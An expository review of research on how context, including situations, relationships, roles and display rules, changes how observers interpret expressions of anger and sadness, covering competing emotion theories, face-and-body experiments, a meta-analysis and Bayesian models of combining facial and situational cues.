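# Why the same expression of anger or sadness means different things in different relationships, roles and cultures

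## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

People read emotion in one another's faces, voices and posture, and they act on what they read. Psychologists have studied how people do this since Charles Darwin published *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* in 1872. For much of that time they worked with photographs of posed faces and tried to remove all other information. Some researchers put an oval frame around each face to hide the hairline and chin. Hess (2025), in *Emotional Behavior*, writes that over the last two decades the field has come to accept that it cannot study expressions without their context.

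"I can't believe you did that", said sharply and with lowered brows, can mean different things depending on who says it and to whom. When a manager says it to an employee who has just sent a client the wrong figures, it may be a warning about the job. A spouse who says it in the same tone may be hurt, and the listener may think at once of the last time it happened. When a five-year-old says it to the brother who knocked over her tower, the adults in the room may have to hide a smile. A stranger who says it in a car park leaves the listener wondering what he did wrong and whether to expect trouble.

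The meaning of tears varies in the same way. Most people take them for grief at a funeral and for joy at a wedding, where nobody rushes to help. In a performance review, the manager may see distress or suspect a bid for leniency. Song, Curtis and Aragón (2021), in *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and Negative Contexts*, studied tears, downturned mouths, clenched fists and bared teeth in happy and unhappy situations in South Korea and the United States. They point out that a researcher who assumed each expression goes with one feeling would never have run such a study.

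### Terms

An *expression* is an observable behaviour of the face, voice or body that others take as showing an emotion. The manager's sharp tone counts whether or not the manager feels anything. Hess says "emotional behavior" can mean either the visible part of an inner state or behaviour from which observers conclude that someone has an emotion. Ideally the two would coincide, but often they do not, and the second sense is the useful one for asking how observers interpret an expression. An expression can also be deliberate without being dishonest. Hess gives the example of someone who feels lousy but forces a smile for a person who has been kind. The smile reflects real appreciation rather than joy.

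Emotion researchers use the word "anger" both for one episode, such as a particular wife's anger in the kitchen last Tuesday, and for the whole set of such episodes. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, the psychologist Barrett and the historian Lida blame this double use for many misunderstandings. The set is an *emotion category*, and its members can differ a great deal. On Barrett and Lida's account, a person may scowl and shout in anger, but may also cry, freeze or laugh, and the goal may be to punish someone, remove an obstacle or feel part of a group. An *emotion label* is the single word that a person, a researcher or a machine assigns to an episode or an expression. The label "angry" might be correct for all four speakers in the example, and the listener would still not know whether to apologise, argue or walk away.

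*Context* covers anything about the event, the expresser, the observer, their relationship or their culture that informs how someone reads the expression.

An *appraisal* is a person's evaluation of an event. The manager may judge that the wrong figures broke a rule, that they put the contract at risk and that there is still time to act. In *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions on trait and ability judgments*, Mauersberger, Hareli and Hess (2026) report that anger usually goes with a blocked goal, a broken norm and high "coping potential", the sense that one has the power to put things right. Sadness usually goes with a blocked goal and low coping potential. So if the employee sees no way to undo the same mistake, he or she may be more likely to cry than to shout. An *action tendency* is what an emotion readies a person to do. The manager is ready to confront someone,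 and the employee is ready to withdraw.

The *social meaning* of an expression is what observers take it to convey, besides the emotion itself, about the expresser, the event and what they should do now. Part of this meaning is the *appeal*, which is what the expresser wants from the people who see the expression. Hess notes that a single display of anger can be a warning to the wrongdoer and a call to joint action for a witness. If the manager speaks sharply to the employee in an open-plan office, the employee gets the warning, while a colleague at the next desk may feel pressed to take the manager's side.

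### Weak, middle and strong claims

"The same expression means different things in different contexts" is ambiguous between at least three claims.

- **Weak:** context helps observers identify which emotion a person is expressing.
- **Middle:** an expression that everyone agrees is anger, or sadness, still differs in social meaning from one setting to another.
- **Strong:** no expression has emotional meaning apart from context.

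Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, that context changes the emotional meaning of a face. Barrett (2022), who defends the strong claim in *Context Reconsidered*, calls this observation "not controversial". Her example is a close-up of a woman with her eyes pinched tight and her mouth agape, apparently screaming in terror. The full photograph shows Serena Williams in triumph after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Researchers who believe that a scowl or a frown has a meaning of its own can accept this example, because they think context adjusts that meaning or settles doubtful cases. According to the meta-analysis *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, defenders of recent basic emotion theory account for context but still take a prototypical face to signal a specific emotion.

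Evidence for one claim need not support the next. In experiments, observers have switched from "disgust" to "anger" when they saw the same face on a body with clenched fists. This supports the weak claim. The strong claim does not follow, because the face may have contributed a meaning of its own that the fists outweighed. Nor does the middle claim, which is about cases where observers' judgment of the emotion stays the same.

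Supporting the middle claim requires cases in which people recognize the same emotion but react to it differently. Hess offers an everyday example in which a child's temper tantrum is likely to amuse people, while a biker gang member's anger may strike them as a serious threat, though both are clearly angry. Reactions could differ in this way even if a scowl were a reliable sign of anger, because they also depend on who is expressing it.

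A defender of the strong claim must also show that when people seem to read emotion from an isolated face, some unnoticed piece of context has supplied the meaning. Barrett argues this about the classic photograph studies, in which participants usually picked an answer from a short list of emotion words. If she is right, the weak claim is almost automatically true. Researchers would still have to study spouses and managers to learn how the social meaning of their anger differs.

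### What an expression is, according to three theories

Basic emotion theorists, who build on Darwin and the psychologist Paul Ekman, regard emotions as brief, distinct states that help people deal with problems of evolutionary importance, such as danger, rivals and the care of offspring. They see an expression as both part of the emotional state and a signal of it. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, list five properties of expressions: they are brief, coherent patterns of behaviour that tend to accompany distinct feelings; they signal the person's state, intentions or assessment of the situation; people in different cultures produce and recognise them in partly similar ways; other mammals show precursors of them in similar situations; and they tend to accompany particular bodily responses. Each emotion has a prototypical expression and a family of variants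 around it. The prototype for anger is furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightly pressed lips, and Ekman counted more than 60 variants. Keltner and Cordaro (2015), in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, describe the links between behaviour and emotion as probabilistic rather than one-to-one. On this view, the lowered brows and sharp voice in the running example would be some evidence of anger in any of the four speakers, and context and norms would adjust the reading.

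Appraisal theorists start from the person's evaluation of the event. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) propose in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* that a person checks in sequence whether an event is new, whether it is pleasant in itself, whether it helps or blocks a goal, and whether the person has the power to deal with it. Other checks concern urgency and social or moral acceptability. The result of each check drives particular facial muscles, so an expression builds up over time from pieces that each reflect one appraisal. An obstacle should lower the brows and tighten the eyelids and lips. A sense of power should then keep the brows down and the lips tight, while a sense of powerlessness should pull down the corners of the mouth and let the eyelids droop. Scherer and colleagues offer such predictions only as approximate guidelines, since the same muscles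 serve many other purposes. They propose that observers first infer the appraisals and then the emotion. The employee would gather from the manager's face that something is in the way and that the manager feels able to deal with it, and would conclude that the manager is angry.

Barrett's theory of constructed emotion starts from the ambiguity of the signals that reach the brain from the body and the outside world. As Barrett and Lida describe it, the brain continually reassembles past experiences that resemble the present situation, uses them to predict what will happen and what to do, and corrects the predictions when the incoming signals differ. This process sorts the signals into a category. When the past experiences are of anger, the person feels anger or perceives it in someone else. Barrett and Lida illustrate flexible categories with a dandelion, which is food in a salad, a weed in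 the garden and a flower in a bouquet. An expression, on this theory, is a physical movement with no built-in emotional meaning. A smile can express anger if the person smiles to intimidate. Barrett's wider thesis of *relational meaning* is that any signal has psychological meaning only in relation to the other signals present, including those in the observer's brain. When a spouse speaks in a sharp tone, the listener's brain would construct anger or hurt from the tone, the words, years of shared experience and the state of the listener's own body.

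Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, tried to reconcile basic emotion theory with the theory of constructed emotion. They found that the two sides largely agree that emotions serve to produce the best reaction to a specific situation. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected the reconciliation and called the theories "intrinsically irreconcilable". This dispute may matter less for the study of social meaning than its tone suggests. Hess observes that the stage at which people impose emotion categories matters less when the question is what observers infer from an expression. Researchers who disagree about the strong claim can therefore still investigate the middle one.

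### Kinds of context

Hess defines context as any stable or passing factor in the expresser, the perceiver or the situation that occurs with an expression and provides relevant information about it. The factor need not be related to the cause of the emotion. An older person's wrinkles count as context because observers see them as part of the expression, although the wrinkles usually mislead. The factor must still have some link to the expression. When someone smiles in the street, the street is context for the smile only if the observer has a reason to connect the two.

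Greenaway, Kalokerinos and Williams (2018), in *Context is Everything (in Emotion Research)*, sort contextual factors into three levels instead: person, situation and culture. They don't offer a definitive list, which they say would be too long. Neither scheme has a separate place for relationships, which matter a good deal to the difference between the spouse and the stranger. The five kinds in the table below include relationships as a separate kind.

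| Kind of context | In the running example | Place in Hess | Place in Greenaway and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Wrong figures sent to a client; a toppled tower | Situation | Situation |
| Expresser | The speaker's age, gender and usual temper | Expresser | Person |
| Observer | The listener's mood, goals and stereotypes | Perceiver | Person |
| Relationship | Years of marriage; none with the stranger | Perceiver, as knowledge of the expresser | Situation |
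| Culture | Whether people accept tears at work | Perceiver's culture; norms of the situation | Culture |

These categories overlap. A manager's rank describes both the manager and the relationship, since the manager outranks the employee but not the stranger in the car park. Wieser and Brosch (2012), in *Faces in Context*, divide context differently, into other people, the physical surroundings, the sender's other channels of communication and the perceiver. In their scheme a sharp voice is context for the face, whereas in the running example it is part of the expression. Barrett makes a more basic objection that researchers who treat context as a separate influence on a facial signal have already assumed that the signal has a meaning of its own.

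Hess concludes that the field still lacks a coherent taxonomy of contexts and of their effects on how people perceive emotion. One study may change the scene behind a photograph while another compares a friend's anger with a stranger's. Both will report an effect of context, but neither result helps much in predicting the other.

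## How the situation changes what people see in a face

Psychologists have tested whether a situation changes how people read a face by showing the same face with different written stories, bodies or photographs of scenes. They usually ask observers which emotion the person is showing.

Barrett's photograph of Serena Williams seems to show terror in close-up and triumph in the full picture. The example, which first appeared in *Context in Emotion Perception* (2011), by Barrett, Mesquita and Gendron, illustrates the effect of context well but cannot measure it. In her 2022 article, Barrett tells readers that the woman is "screaming in terror" before they can judge for themselves, so they already have some context. A proper test needs many faces, and observers who have not been told what emotion to see.

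### Stories, bodies and scenes

In *Do Facial Expressions Signal Specific Emotions?*, Carroll and Russell (1996) showed observers posed faces and described the situation in words. One of the faces was the exaggerated scowl that researchers use to stand for anger. According to *Context in Emotion Perception*, observers were more likely to see fear in the scowl when it came with a description of danger. Similarly, someone who learns that a lorry has just missed the shouting stranger in the car park may decide that the stranger is frightened rather than angry.

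Stories have a drawback as a test because an observer who reads about danger could answer "afraid" without looking at the face.

People seem to find it hard to ignore the surroundings when they judge a face. In *Angry, Disgusted, or Afraid?* (2008), Aviezer, Hassin and colleagues took faces that people call disgusted when they see them alone and put them on bodies that showed another emotion, such as anger or sadness. Observers were told to attend to the face, but they often said it showed the body's emotion, as Steward and colleagues recount in their 2025 meta-analysis, *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*. Righart and de Gelder told observers to ignore the scene behind a face, but the observers were still more likely to call a face disgusted in front of rubbish than in front of flowers. When they chose a different emotion, it often matched the scene.

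Faces also change how people read bodies. Lecker and colleagues (2020) combined happy, angry, fearful and disgusted faces with bodies and asked people to judge one or the other. A conflicting body lowered correct answers about the face by 39.8%, while a conflicting face lowered correct answers about the body by 20.5% (reported in Lennon, 2024, *Individual Differences in Contextual Effects on Interpreting Facial Expressions*, doctoral thesis, University of Nottingham Malaysia).

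Strictly, the experiments with bodies show only that people read a face together with the rest of the expression, because a clenched fist is part of how someone shows anger and hardly counts as the situation. Experiments with stories and scenes are closer to the case of the manager and the wrong figures, where observers have to take the event itself into account.

Studies of this kind usually use posed faces, but *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012) used real ones, including those of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. From the face alone, observers could not tell whether something good or bad had happened. When the same faces appeared with a winner's or a loser's body, observers rated the faces themselves as positive or negative to match. Serena Williams's face is therefore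 not unusual, and the faces of winners and losers may look much alike at the height of a match. The finding concerns telling good from bad in intense moments, so it doesn't show how well people can tell mild sadness from mild annoyance in a colleague's face.

### How large the effect is

Steward and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. They looked for studies in which observers judged a face alone, or a body or scene alone, and also judged the face together with the body or scene. They found 752 effects on emotion labelling in 30 articles. Each effect is a change in *agreement*, the share of observers who chose the label that the researchers had given the picture beforehand.

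Agreement rose by 12.6 percentage points on average when the added picture showed the same emotion, and fell by 29.1 points when it showed a different one. Of the individual effects, 85% went in the expected direction.

The difference between 12.6 and 29.1 may be partly arithmetic. If 85 out of 100 observers already call a face angry, pairing it with an angry body can raise that number by at most 15, while pairing it with a sad body could lower it by as much as 85. The team also suggests that people are especially sensitive to unexpected information.

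The team found no reliable difference between the influence of faces and that of their surroundings once they allowed for how clear each picture was and whether the two matched. Without those adjustments, adding a face to a body or scene changed agreement by 30.9 points, while adding a body or scene to a face changed it by 14.2. That comparison is unfair because experimenters tend to use exaggerated faces that are very easy to label, and the bodies beside them may be harder. The team therefore measured each picture's clarity by the agreement it got when shown alone.

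They conclude that the evidence does not support a special priority for faces. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the two have equal influence. For conflicting pairs, their model still estimated a larger influence for faces, and the margin of error was wide enough to include both no difference and a very large one.

In matching pairs, a clearer addition raised agreement more, mostly because agreement had more room to rise when the starting picture was unclear. In conflicting pairs, clarity made no detectable difference, even though a clear body might be expected to override an unclear face. Nobody has fully explained this pattern, and models of how people combine cues have to account for both results. There were no reliable differences between emotion categories, so these results give no sign that surroundings matter more for anger than for sadness.

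The team warns that the true effects may be smaller than these estimates, because a statistical check found signs of publication bias, which arises when striking results are published more easily than weak ones. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would produce, and the factors the team examined left much of that variation unexplained. The team rates its confidence in the evidence as moderate. The direction of the effect is in little doubt, but the two averages cover very different experiments, and a new study could easily find an effect far from either average.

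The meta-analysis also covers only some kinds of context. Steward and colleagues left out studies that used only written stories. They had planned to compare bodies with scenes but could not, because every scene in their data included a body.

Many researchers call agreement "accuracy". Steward and colleagues avoid the word because the assigned label comes from a source such as expert ratings, which cannot establish what the person in the picture felt. If nine out of ten colleagues call the manager's face angry, agreement is 90%, even if the manager is terrified of losing the client. "Accuracy" makes even less sense when a picture combines one person's disgusted face with another's angry body, because the person shown does not exist. A 29-point fall in agreement means that observers chose the researchers' label less often, which does not show that the context misled them. In the Williams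 photograph, the context brings people closer to the truth.

### Posed faces and mismatched bodies

A fair criticism of these experiments is that they create the conflicts they study. Researchers may paste a disgusted face onto a fighting body, but people who smell rotten food rarely raise their fists, so observers have to interpret a combination they would seldom see elsewhere. These artificial conflicts produced the largest effects in the meta-analysis. The 29-point figure is therefore not a good estimate of how often context changes people's minds at home or at work.

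Experiments with posed faces may understate how much people rely on everything else, though, if everyday faces are less clear than posed ones. Van den Stock and colleagues (2007) blended happy and fearful faces in different proportions and put them on happy or fearful bodies. Lennon reports that the body had little influence on how people judged clearly happy or clearly fearful faces, and more on how they judged the ambiguous ones. Steward and colleagues give an everyday example of a face that doesn't match its situation, a child who looks anxious at a birthday party. They also note that observers more often take real expressions of fear for surprise than for fear.

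In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) used 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors detailed scenarios to portray. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley. In another, a woman confronts the lover who rejected her, and his wife, as the couple leave a restaurant. Each face therefore came with the situation the actor was portraying, rather than one invented to conflict with it.

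Three groups rated this material for 13 emotions, with each person rating about 30 items. One group of 839 people read only the scenarios, another of 842 saw only the faces, and a third of 845 saw both. This design addresses the weakness of the story method because the researchers could check how far the text alone explained the answers.

Ratings of the face with its scenario matched ratings of the scenario alone (median correlation 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match) more closely than ratings of the face alone (0.66). The correlation between ratings of the face alone and the scenario alone was only 0.37. So even when a professional actor had made a face for a particular situation, people who saw only the face often read something else in it. The face still contributed, since the scenario did not predict the combined ratings perfectly.

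The scenario predicted the combined rating better than the face did for 12 of the 13 emotions, including sadness, but not for anger. A story may change how people read an angry face less than it changes how they read a sad one. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, particularly as the meta-analysis found no such difference between emotions when the context was a body or a scene. The actors also varied in how they showed anger. They scowled in only about 30% of their portrayals of it, and about half of all their scowls were for scenarios that participants had rated as evoking some other emotion.

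Le Mau and colleagues answer the complaint about conflicting pairs better than the complaint about posing. Their actors were skilled but still posing, and participants saw each face only in a still photograph, while the written scenarios were full of detail. On average, participants found 29% of the 13 emotions in a scenario but only 11% in a face. A film of the same actor might have conveyed more. The experiment does show that context changes people's judgements even when nobody has deliberately mismatched the face and the situation.

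### Do people see a different face or give a different answer?

Suppose two observers change their answer from "disgusted" to "angry" when they see the body. One may see the face differently, while the other may see the same face as before, notice that it does not fit the body, and choose the label that fits the body. An experimenter who shows one picture at a time and asks for a label cannot distinguish these two cases. Lennon raises this objection to most of the research on bodies and faces.

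Some evidence suggests that context affects an early stage of seeing. Aviezer and colleagues (2008) tracked observers' eyes and found that people looked at the eye region of an angry face sooner when it was on an angry body than when it was on a disgusted one. On the disgusted body, they looked equally at the eyes and the mouth, as people typically do with disgusted faces. Meeren and colleagues (2005) recorded brain responses to combinations of faces and bodies and found signs that the brain was already combining the two within 115 milliseconds. *Faces do not speak for themselves when it comes to emotion*, an online note to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, describes people who tried to copy the face in a picture and ended up looking more distressed than the face did. Barrett thinks they added distress from their own concept of it. But the copying task is open to the same objection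 as the labels, because someone who has concluded that a person is in distress may well exaggerate it when copying the face.

Teufel and colleagues (2019) used a test that depends less on how people decide to answer. After people look at an angry face for a while, an ambiguous face tends to look less angry to them. If an angry body makes a disgusted face look angry, then looking at the two together should have a similar after-effect. The bodies changed how people classified the faces but not the after-effect, which suggests that the change came after the early stages of perception.

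Lennon used a different method, in which 84 people of Asian origin, aged 18 to 34, saw two faces side by side for one second and chose the one that looked closer to neutral. The faces came from series that ran from full anger through neutral to full happiness. In each trial, the two faces had either no body, the same happy body or the same angry body. Because the two bodies were identical, judging by the body could not help people choose.

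Suppose people see a slightly angry face and an equally slightly happy one, and choose which looks more neutral. When the faces appear without bodies, people should choose each about half the time. If an angry body makes every face look angrier, then putting both faces on angry bodies should make the slightly happy one look closer to neutral, and people should choose it more often.

Adding a happy or angry body did not reliably change how people, as a group, saw a neutral face. On a scale from −50 for full anger to +50 for full happiness, they saw the face on average as 3.2 without a body, 3.7 with a happy body and 3.1 with an angry one. Differences that small could easily be chance. Lennon also tested each person separately for each kind of body and found a significant shift in the expected direction in only six of 168 tests.

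The bodies may have had so little effect because happiness and anger are hard to confuse. In a further experiment, Lennon used emotions that people confuse more easily and found that both what people saw and the labels they chose shifted towards the body's emotion. The two shifts appeared to be independent, so Lennon still attributes the change in labels to a stage after perception, such as deciding what to answer. All the participants in the first experiment were judging Caucasian faces, which may have been less familiar to them.

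The thesis therefore gives good reason to doubt that people always see a face differently when they label it differently, but it does not show that perception never changes. Context probably has much of its effect when people choose a label, and it may also change what they see when the expression is easily confused with another.

It hardly matters for the weak claim whether the situation changes how a face looks to people or only what they conclude from it. An employee who decides that the manager is angry will prepare for trouble either way. The difference matters more for the strong claim, because a scowl that looks much the same in every setting could still have a meaning of its own, which observers sometimes override.

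### The contexts that these experiments leave out

These studies support the weak claim and hardly test relationships, roles or norms. The people in the pictures are generally strangers to the observers, who will not have to answer them. The woman outside the restaurant in Schatz's scenario has a history with the man she confronts, but Le Mau and colleagues did not compare her with a woman confronting a stranger, a junior colleague or her father in the same way.

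These experiments are also limited by the question they ask observers. If everyone calls both the manager and the five-year-old angry, an experiment that asks only for labels will find no difference between them. To test the middle claim, a researcher would have to ask something else, such as what observers think the angry person wants and what they themselves would do next.

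## How observers combine an expression with what they know

Someone who sees a tennis player scream at the end of a match usually knows the score too. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, proposed a formula for how people put two such pieces of information together. It rests on a *lay theory* of emotion, the beliefs that ordinary people hold about what causes emotions and what emotions cause. In this lay theory, a situation causes an emotion and the emotion causes an expression:

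situation → emotion → expression

Observers can see the event and the expression, but have to infer what happens in between. The lay theory of emotion could be wrong about emotions and still correctly describe how observers make this inference, so researchers on either side of the dispute over constructed emotion can use it.

### The formula

Let e stand for the emotion, s for the situation and f for the face. P(e|s) is the probability of an emotion given the situation, such as the chance that a player who has just lost is angry. P(e|f) is its probability given the face alone. P(e) is its *prior* probability, before the observer knows the situation or sees the face. The observer wants to estimate P(e|s,f), the probability of the emotion given both.

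1. Start with what the situation suggests, and adjust it by how likely this face would be if the person felt that emotion in that situation. By Bayes' rule, P(e|s,f) is proportional to P(e|s) × P(f|e,s).
2. Assume that the situation affects the face only through the emotion. An angry winner and an angry loser would then be equally likely to scream like this, and P(f|e,s) becomes P(f|e).
3. Researchers usually ask people to read emotions from faces, not to predict faces from emotions, so turn the last term around. Bayes' rule gives P(f|e) = P(e|f) × P(f) / P(e). P(f) is the same for every emotion and drops out of the comparison.

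The result is:

P(e|s,f) ∝ P(e|s) × P(e|f) / P(e)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for each emotion, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Both readings already reflect how common the emotion is, so multiplying them counts that twice, and dividing by P(e) corrects for this.

The table applies the formula to the screaming player, with invented numbers.

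| | Anger | Sadness | Elation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Face alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Win alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **Face and win** | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Loss alone | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Face and loss** | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

For elation after a win, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.675. Anger comes to 0.100 and sadness to 0.017. The total is 0.792, so elation's share is about 85%.

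The scream makes little difference after a win, because the score has already made both anger and sadness unlikely. It makes a large difference after a loss, because the score leaves anger and sadness about equally likely and the face makes anger much more likely than sadness. In both cases, the face multiplies the odds of anger against sadness by six. The formula therefore treats a face as evidence of fixed strength that the observer can use in different situations, which a basic emotion theorist could accept.

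Ambiguous faces have less influence without any extra rule. If people read a face as 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the same as the priors, the face doesn't change their judgment. This fits what Steward and colleagues found for matching pairs, but it fits their conflicting pairs less well, since clarity made no detectable difference there.

### From a gambling game to richer situations

Ong and colleagues tested the formula with a character who spins a wheel and wins one of three sums of money. In their first experiment, people judged the character's feelings by the size of the prize and how it compared with the wheel's average payout. Falling short of that average affected their judgments more than exceeding it by the same amount. Observers can therefore reduce an event to a few features instead of remembering how people feel after every possible event, much as appraisal theorists suggest people do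 with their own experiences.

In a later experiment, 465 people saw the prize, a computer-generated face or both, and rated eight emotions. The experimenters paired faces and prizes at random, so a big winner might scowl. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.812 with the ratings people gave when they saw both, compared with 0.733 for the face alone and 0.692 for the prize alone.

Spinning a wheel for money is a simple situation, since almost everyone who does it wants more money. In *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to Le Mau and colleagues' ratings of actors' faces and written scenarios. To estimate the priors, they also asked 45 people how likely they were to see each of the 13 emotions in daily life.

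In this first study, the situation alone again predicted the joint judgments better than the face alone did (correlations of 0.865 and 0.660). The formula's correlation was 0.840. Its typical error (0.071) was only slightly smaller than that of the face alone (0.075), while the situation alone had a much smaller error (0.042).

Some of this may come from the arithmetic, because multiplying two sets of probabilities often gives a more extreme result than either. The team had also calculated its probabilities from ratings of how intense each emotion was. When it used ratings of certainty instead, it found no reliable difference between the formula and the situation alone, so adding the face still brought no clear benefit.

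The formula did better than the situation alone for happiness and amusement, and worse for awe, embarrassment, fear, interest, pride and shame. There was no reliable difference for anger or sadness. Goel and colleagues suggest that people use the face more for emotions whose expressions they see often, such as happiness. Their analysis also casts doubt on the exception for anger that Le Mau and colleagues had found in the same ratings. In the new analysis, the scenario predicted joint judgments better than the face did for every emotion except amusement, including anger.

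People also differed in which of the three predictions best matched their answers. In three further studies with 44 of the face and scenario pairs, the situation alone was closest for 59%, 63% and 77% of participants, the formula for 23%, 30% and 20%, and the face alone for 18%, 7% and 4%. When the team retested people two weeks later, their reliance on the situation and their tendency to combine it with the face were moderately stable, but their reliance on the face was not. Those who relied more on the situation did somewhat better on a test of which emotions go with which situations (correlations of 0.28 and 0.34). The test counts the most common answer as correct, so it may partly measure how conventional a person's expectations are.

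### Weighting or averaging

In *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* (Ortega, Murai and Whitney, 2025), 944 students across three experiments watched silent clips, mostly from Hollywood films. They rated how pleasant or unpleasant a person's feelings were, and how intense. They saw the person with the surroundings blurred, the surroundings with the person blurred, or the whole scene.

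The team compared two ways of predicting the ratings of the whole picture. One was a simple average of the rating for the person and the rating for the surroundings. The other was Ong's formula, which in this setting gives more weight to whichever of the two ratings is less ambiguous. The team measured ambiguity by how widely observers' ratings varied. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the ratings of the whole picture.

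| Experiment | Person alone | Surroundings alone | Simple average | Weighted by ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still frames, group ratings (593 people) | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.895 | 0.872 |
| Moving clips, group ratings (227 people) | 0.853 | 0.839 | 0.906 | 0.886 |
| Moving clips, individual ratings (124 people) | 0.548 | 0.478 | 0.589 | 0.596 |

Simple averaging did better than weighting in both experiments with group ratings, although the two methods did equally well for the moving clips on another measure of fit. Weighting did better only in the third experiment, where each participant rated all three versions and the team predicted each person's ratings of the whole picture from their ratings of the other two versions. The correlations are lower in that experiment because one person's ratings are noisier than a group's average.

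The margin in the third experiment, 0.596 against 0.589, is statistically reliable but tiny. Either method accounts for roughly 35% of the variation in a person's ratings, and simple averaging fit some participants' ratings better. The weights also came from how much ratings varied across the whole group, so the experiment did not measure how uncertain each person was. Ortega and colleagues conclude that people follow a Bayesian framework, which seems too strong for a difference of 0.007. They have much better evidence that people combine the two sources in some way. Predictions that used only one source at a time did clearly worse in all three experiments, even when they used whichever source was less ambiguous at that moment.

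### Why the two papers disagree about the face

Goel and colleagues found that the face added little beyond the situation. Ortega and colleagues found that the person predicted people's judgments slightly better than the surroundings did, and that the two together predicted them better than either alone. These findings may conflict less than they seem to.

Goel's participants saw a still face and read an account of what had happened. Ortega's participants saw a whole person, with posture and gestures, and had to guess what was going on from silent pictures. In two of the three experiments, the person moved. A woman's face adds less when readers already know she is confronting the man who rejected her than when viewers see a room full of people they can't hear. Ortega's team never tested the face without the body, so its results show the value of the two together.

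The questions also differed. Outside the most intense moments, a face may show fairly well whether someone feels good or bad, but not whether the feeling is shame or sadness. It would then look more useful on Ortega's scales than in a choice among 13 emotions. Neither team varied these features one at a time, so the two papers don't show which matters most. Under Ong's formula, the clearer source should count for more, so the ranking isn't fixed. In the gambling game, where the faces were caricatures and the situation was only a sum of money, the face did better.

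The way researchers ask the question can also change the answer. In *Leveraging facial expressions and contextual information to investigate opaque representations of emotions*, Anzellotti, Houlihan and colleagues (2019) showed people the faces of real tennis players and told some of them whether the player had won or lost the point. Some participants spread 100 points across seven levels from negative to positive. The formula's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.89 for wins and 0.96 for losses. Other participants judged how likely a single level was, and for them the correlation was 0.95 for losses but only 0.27 for wins.

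In a further experiment, Anzellotti and colleagues told participants only that each face belonged to a tennis player at the end of a rally, not who had won it. These participants judged positive emotions more likely than did people who saw the same faces without any information. The researchers suggest that when people see only a face, they imagine situations that could have produced it and weigh the emotions by how likely those situations are. If so, P(e|f), the probability of an emotion given a face, already includes guesses about the situation. A defender of the strong claim needs to find this kind of hidden context, though the experiment does not show that the face itself contributes nothing.

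### When the situation changes the face directly

The weakest step in the derivation is the second, which assumes that the situation affects the face only through the emotion. Suppose a player who has just lost a final walks to the net and smiles at the winner. The occasion calls for a smile whatever the player feels, so the chain needs another link:

situation → emotion → expression

situation → expression

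Goel and colleagues propose adding the second link but did not test it. One reason for the link is display rules, the norms about who may show which emotion to whom and when. Goel and colleagues point out that people would expect anger at a boss to look quite different from anger at a driver who cuts them off.

With this link, the derivation has to stop at its first step:

P(e|s,f) ∝ P(e|s) × P(f|e,s)

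The observer now has to know how likely a person feeling each emotion is to make this face in this situation, not just how people usually look when they are happy or angry.

In the earlier example, the probabilities after a loss were 0.45 for anger, 0.50 for sadness and 0.05 for elation. If people in general smile 80% of the time when they are elated and 5% of the time when they are angry or sad, an observer who relied on those rates would give a smiling loser a 46% chance of being elated. But if nine losers in ten smile at the net whatever they feel, the smile provides no evidence about the emotion, and the chance of elation stays at 5%. A scowl at the net may be better evidence of anger than a scowl in a car park, because a player who was only tired would probably still have smiled.

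Norms can also make people perform an emotion. A coach may shout at half-time because the players expect it, and a newcomer who doesn't know this may conclude that the coach is furious. To avoid this mistake, the newcomer would have to know the custom and whether this coach follows it. Knowing how the coach behaves away from the players would also help.

In Ong and colleagues' fourth experiment, a cue changed its meaning even without such a norm. The character said a word after the spin instead of making a face. People who saw only the word "dang" rated the character's happiness at 2.66 out of 9, while one large prize, shown alone, led to a rating of 8.18. When the two were shown together, the rating was 8.75, although "dang" should have lowered it if the word were simply evidence of unhappiness. The team suspects that people took the word as sarcasm or exaggeration.

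If the situation can affect an expression directly, the same smile may be strong evidence of happiness in one place and no evidence in another. This brings the model closer to the strong claim, but an observer might still start from what a smile usually means and then adjust for the situation. To compare the two versions of the model, researchers would need many examples of the same emotion in situations with different norms.

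### Working out what someone believed and wanted

An observer who knows what happened may still not know what it meant to the person. Winning $100 is exciting for someone who expected $50 and disappointing for someone who expected $200. The observer therefore has to work out what the person wanted and expected.

In the doctoral thesis *A computational framework for emotion understanding*, Houlihan (2022) studied this using a television game show in which pairs of players faced a high-stakes prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Observers who only read what had happened made detailed and consistent predictions of the players' emotions, but the emotions that observers saw in the players' expressions did not distinguish one outcome from another. Observers interpreted the expressions based on what they thought a player would feel,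 and they made systematic mistakes when they tried to infer the outcome from an expression.

In Houlihan's model of how people predict emotions, an observer first uses a player's choice to infer what the player wanted, which may include fairness or a good reputation as well as money. The observer then works out how the player would appraise the result, and from that predicts the emotion. Suppose one player cooperates and the other takes everything. An observer who thinks the first player trusted the second will probably expect anger at the betrayal. If the first player seemed to expect betrayal and cooperated mainly to look good on television, the observer may expect less anger and perhaps some satisfaction.

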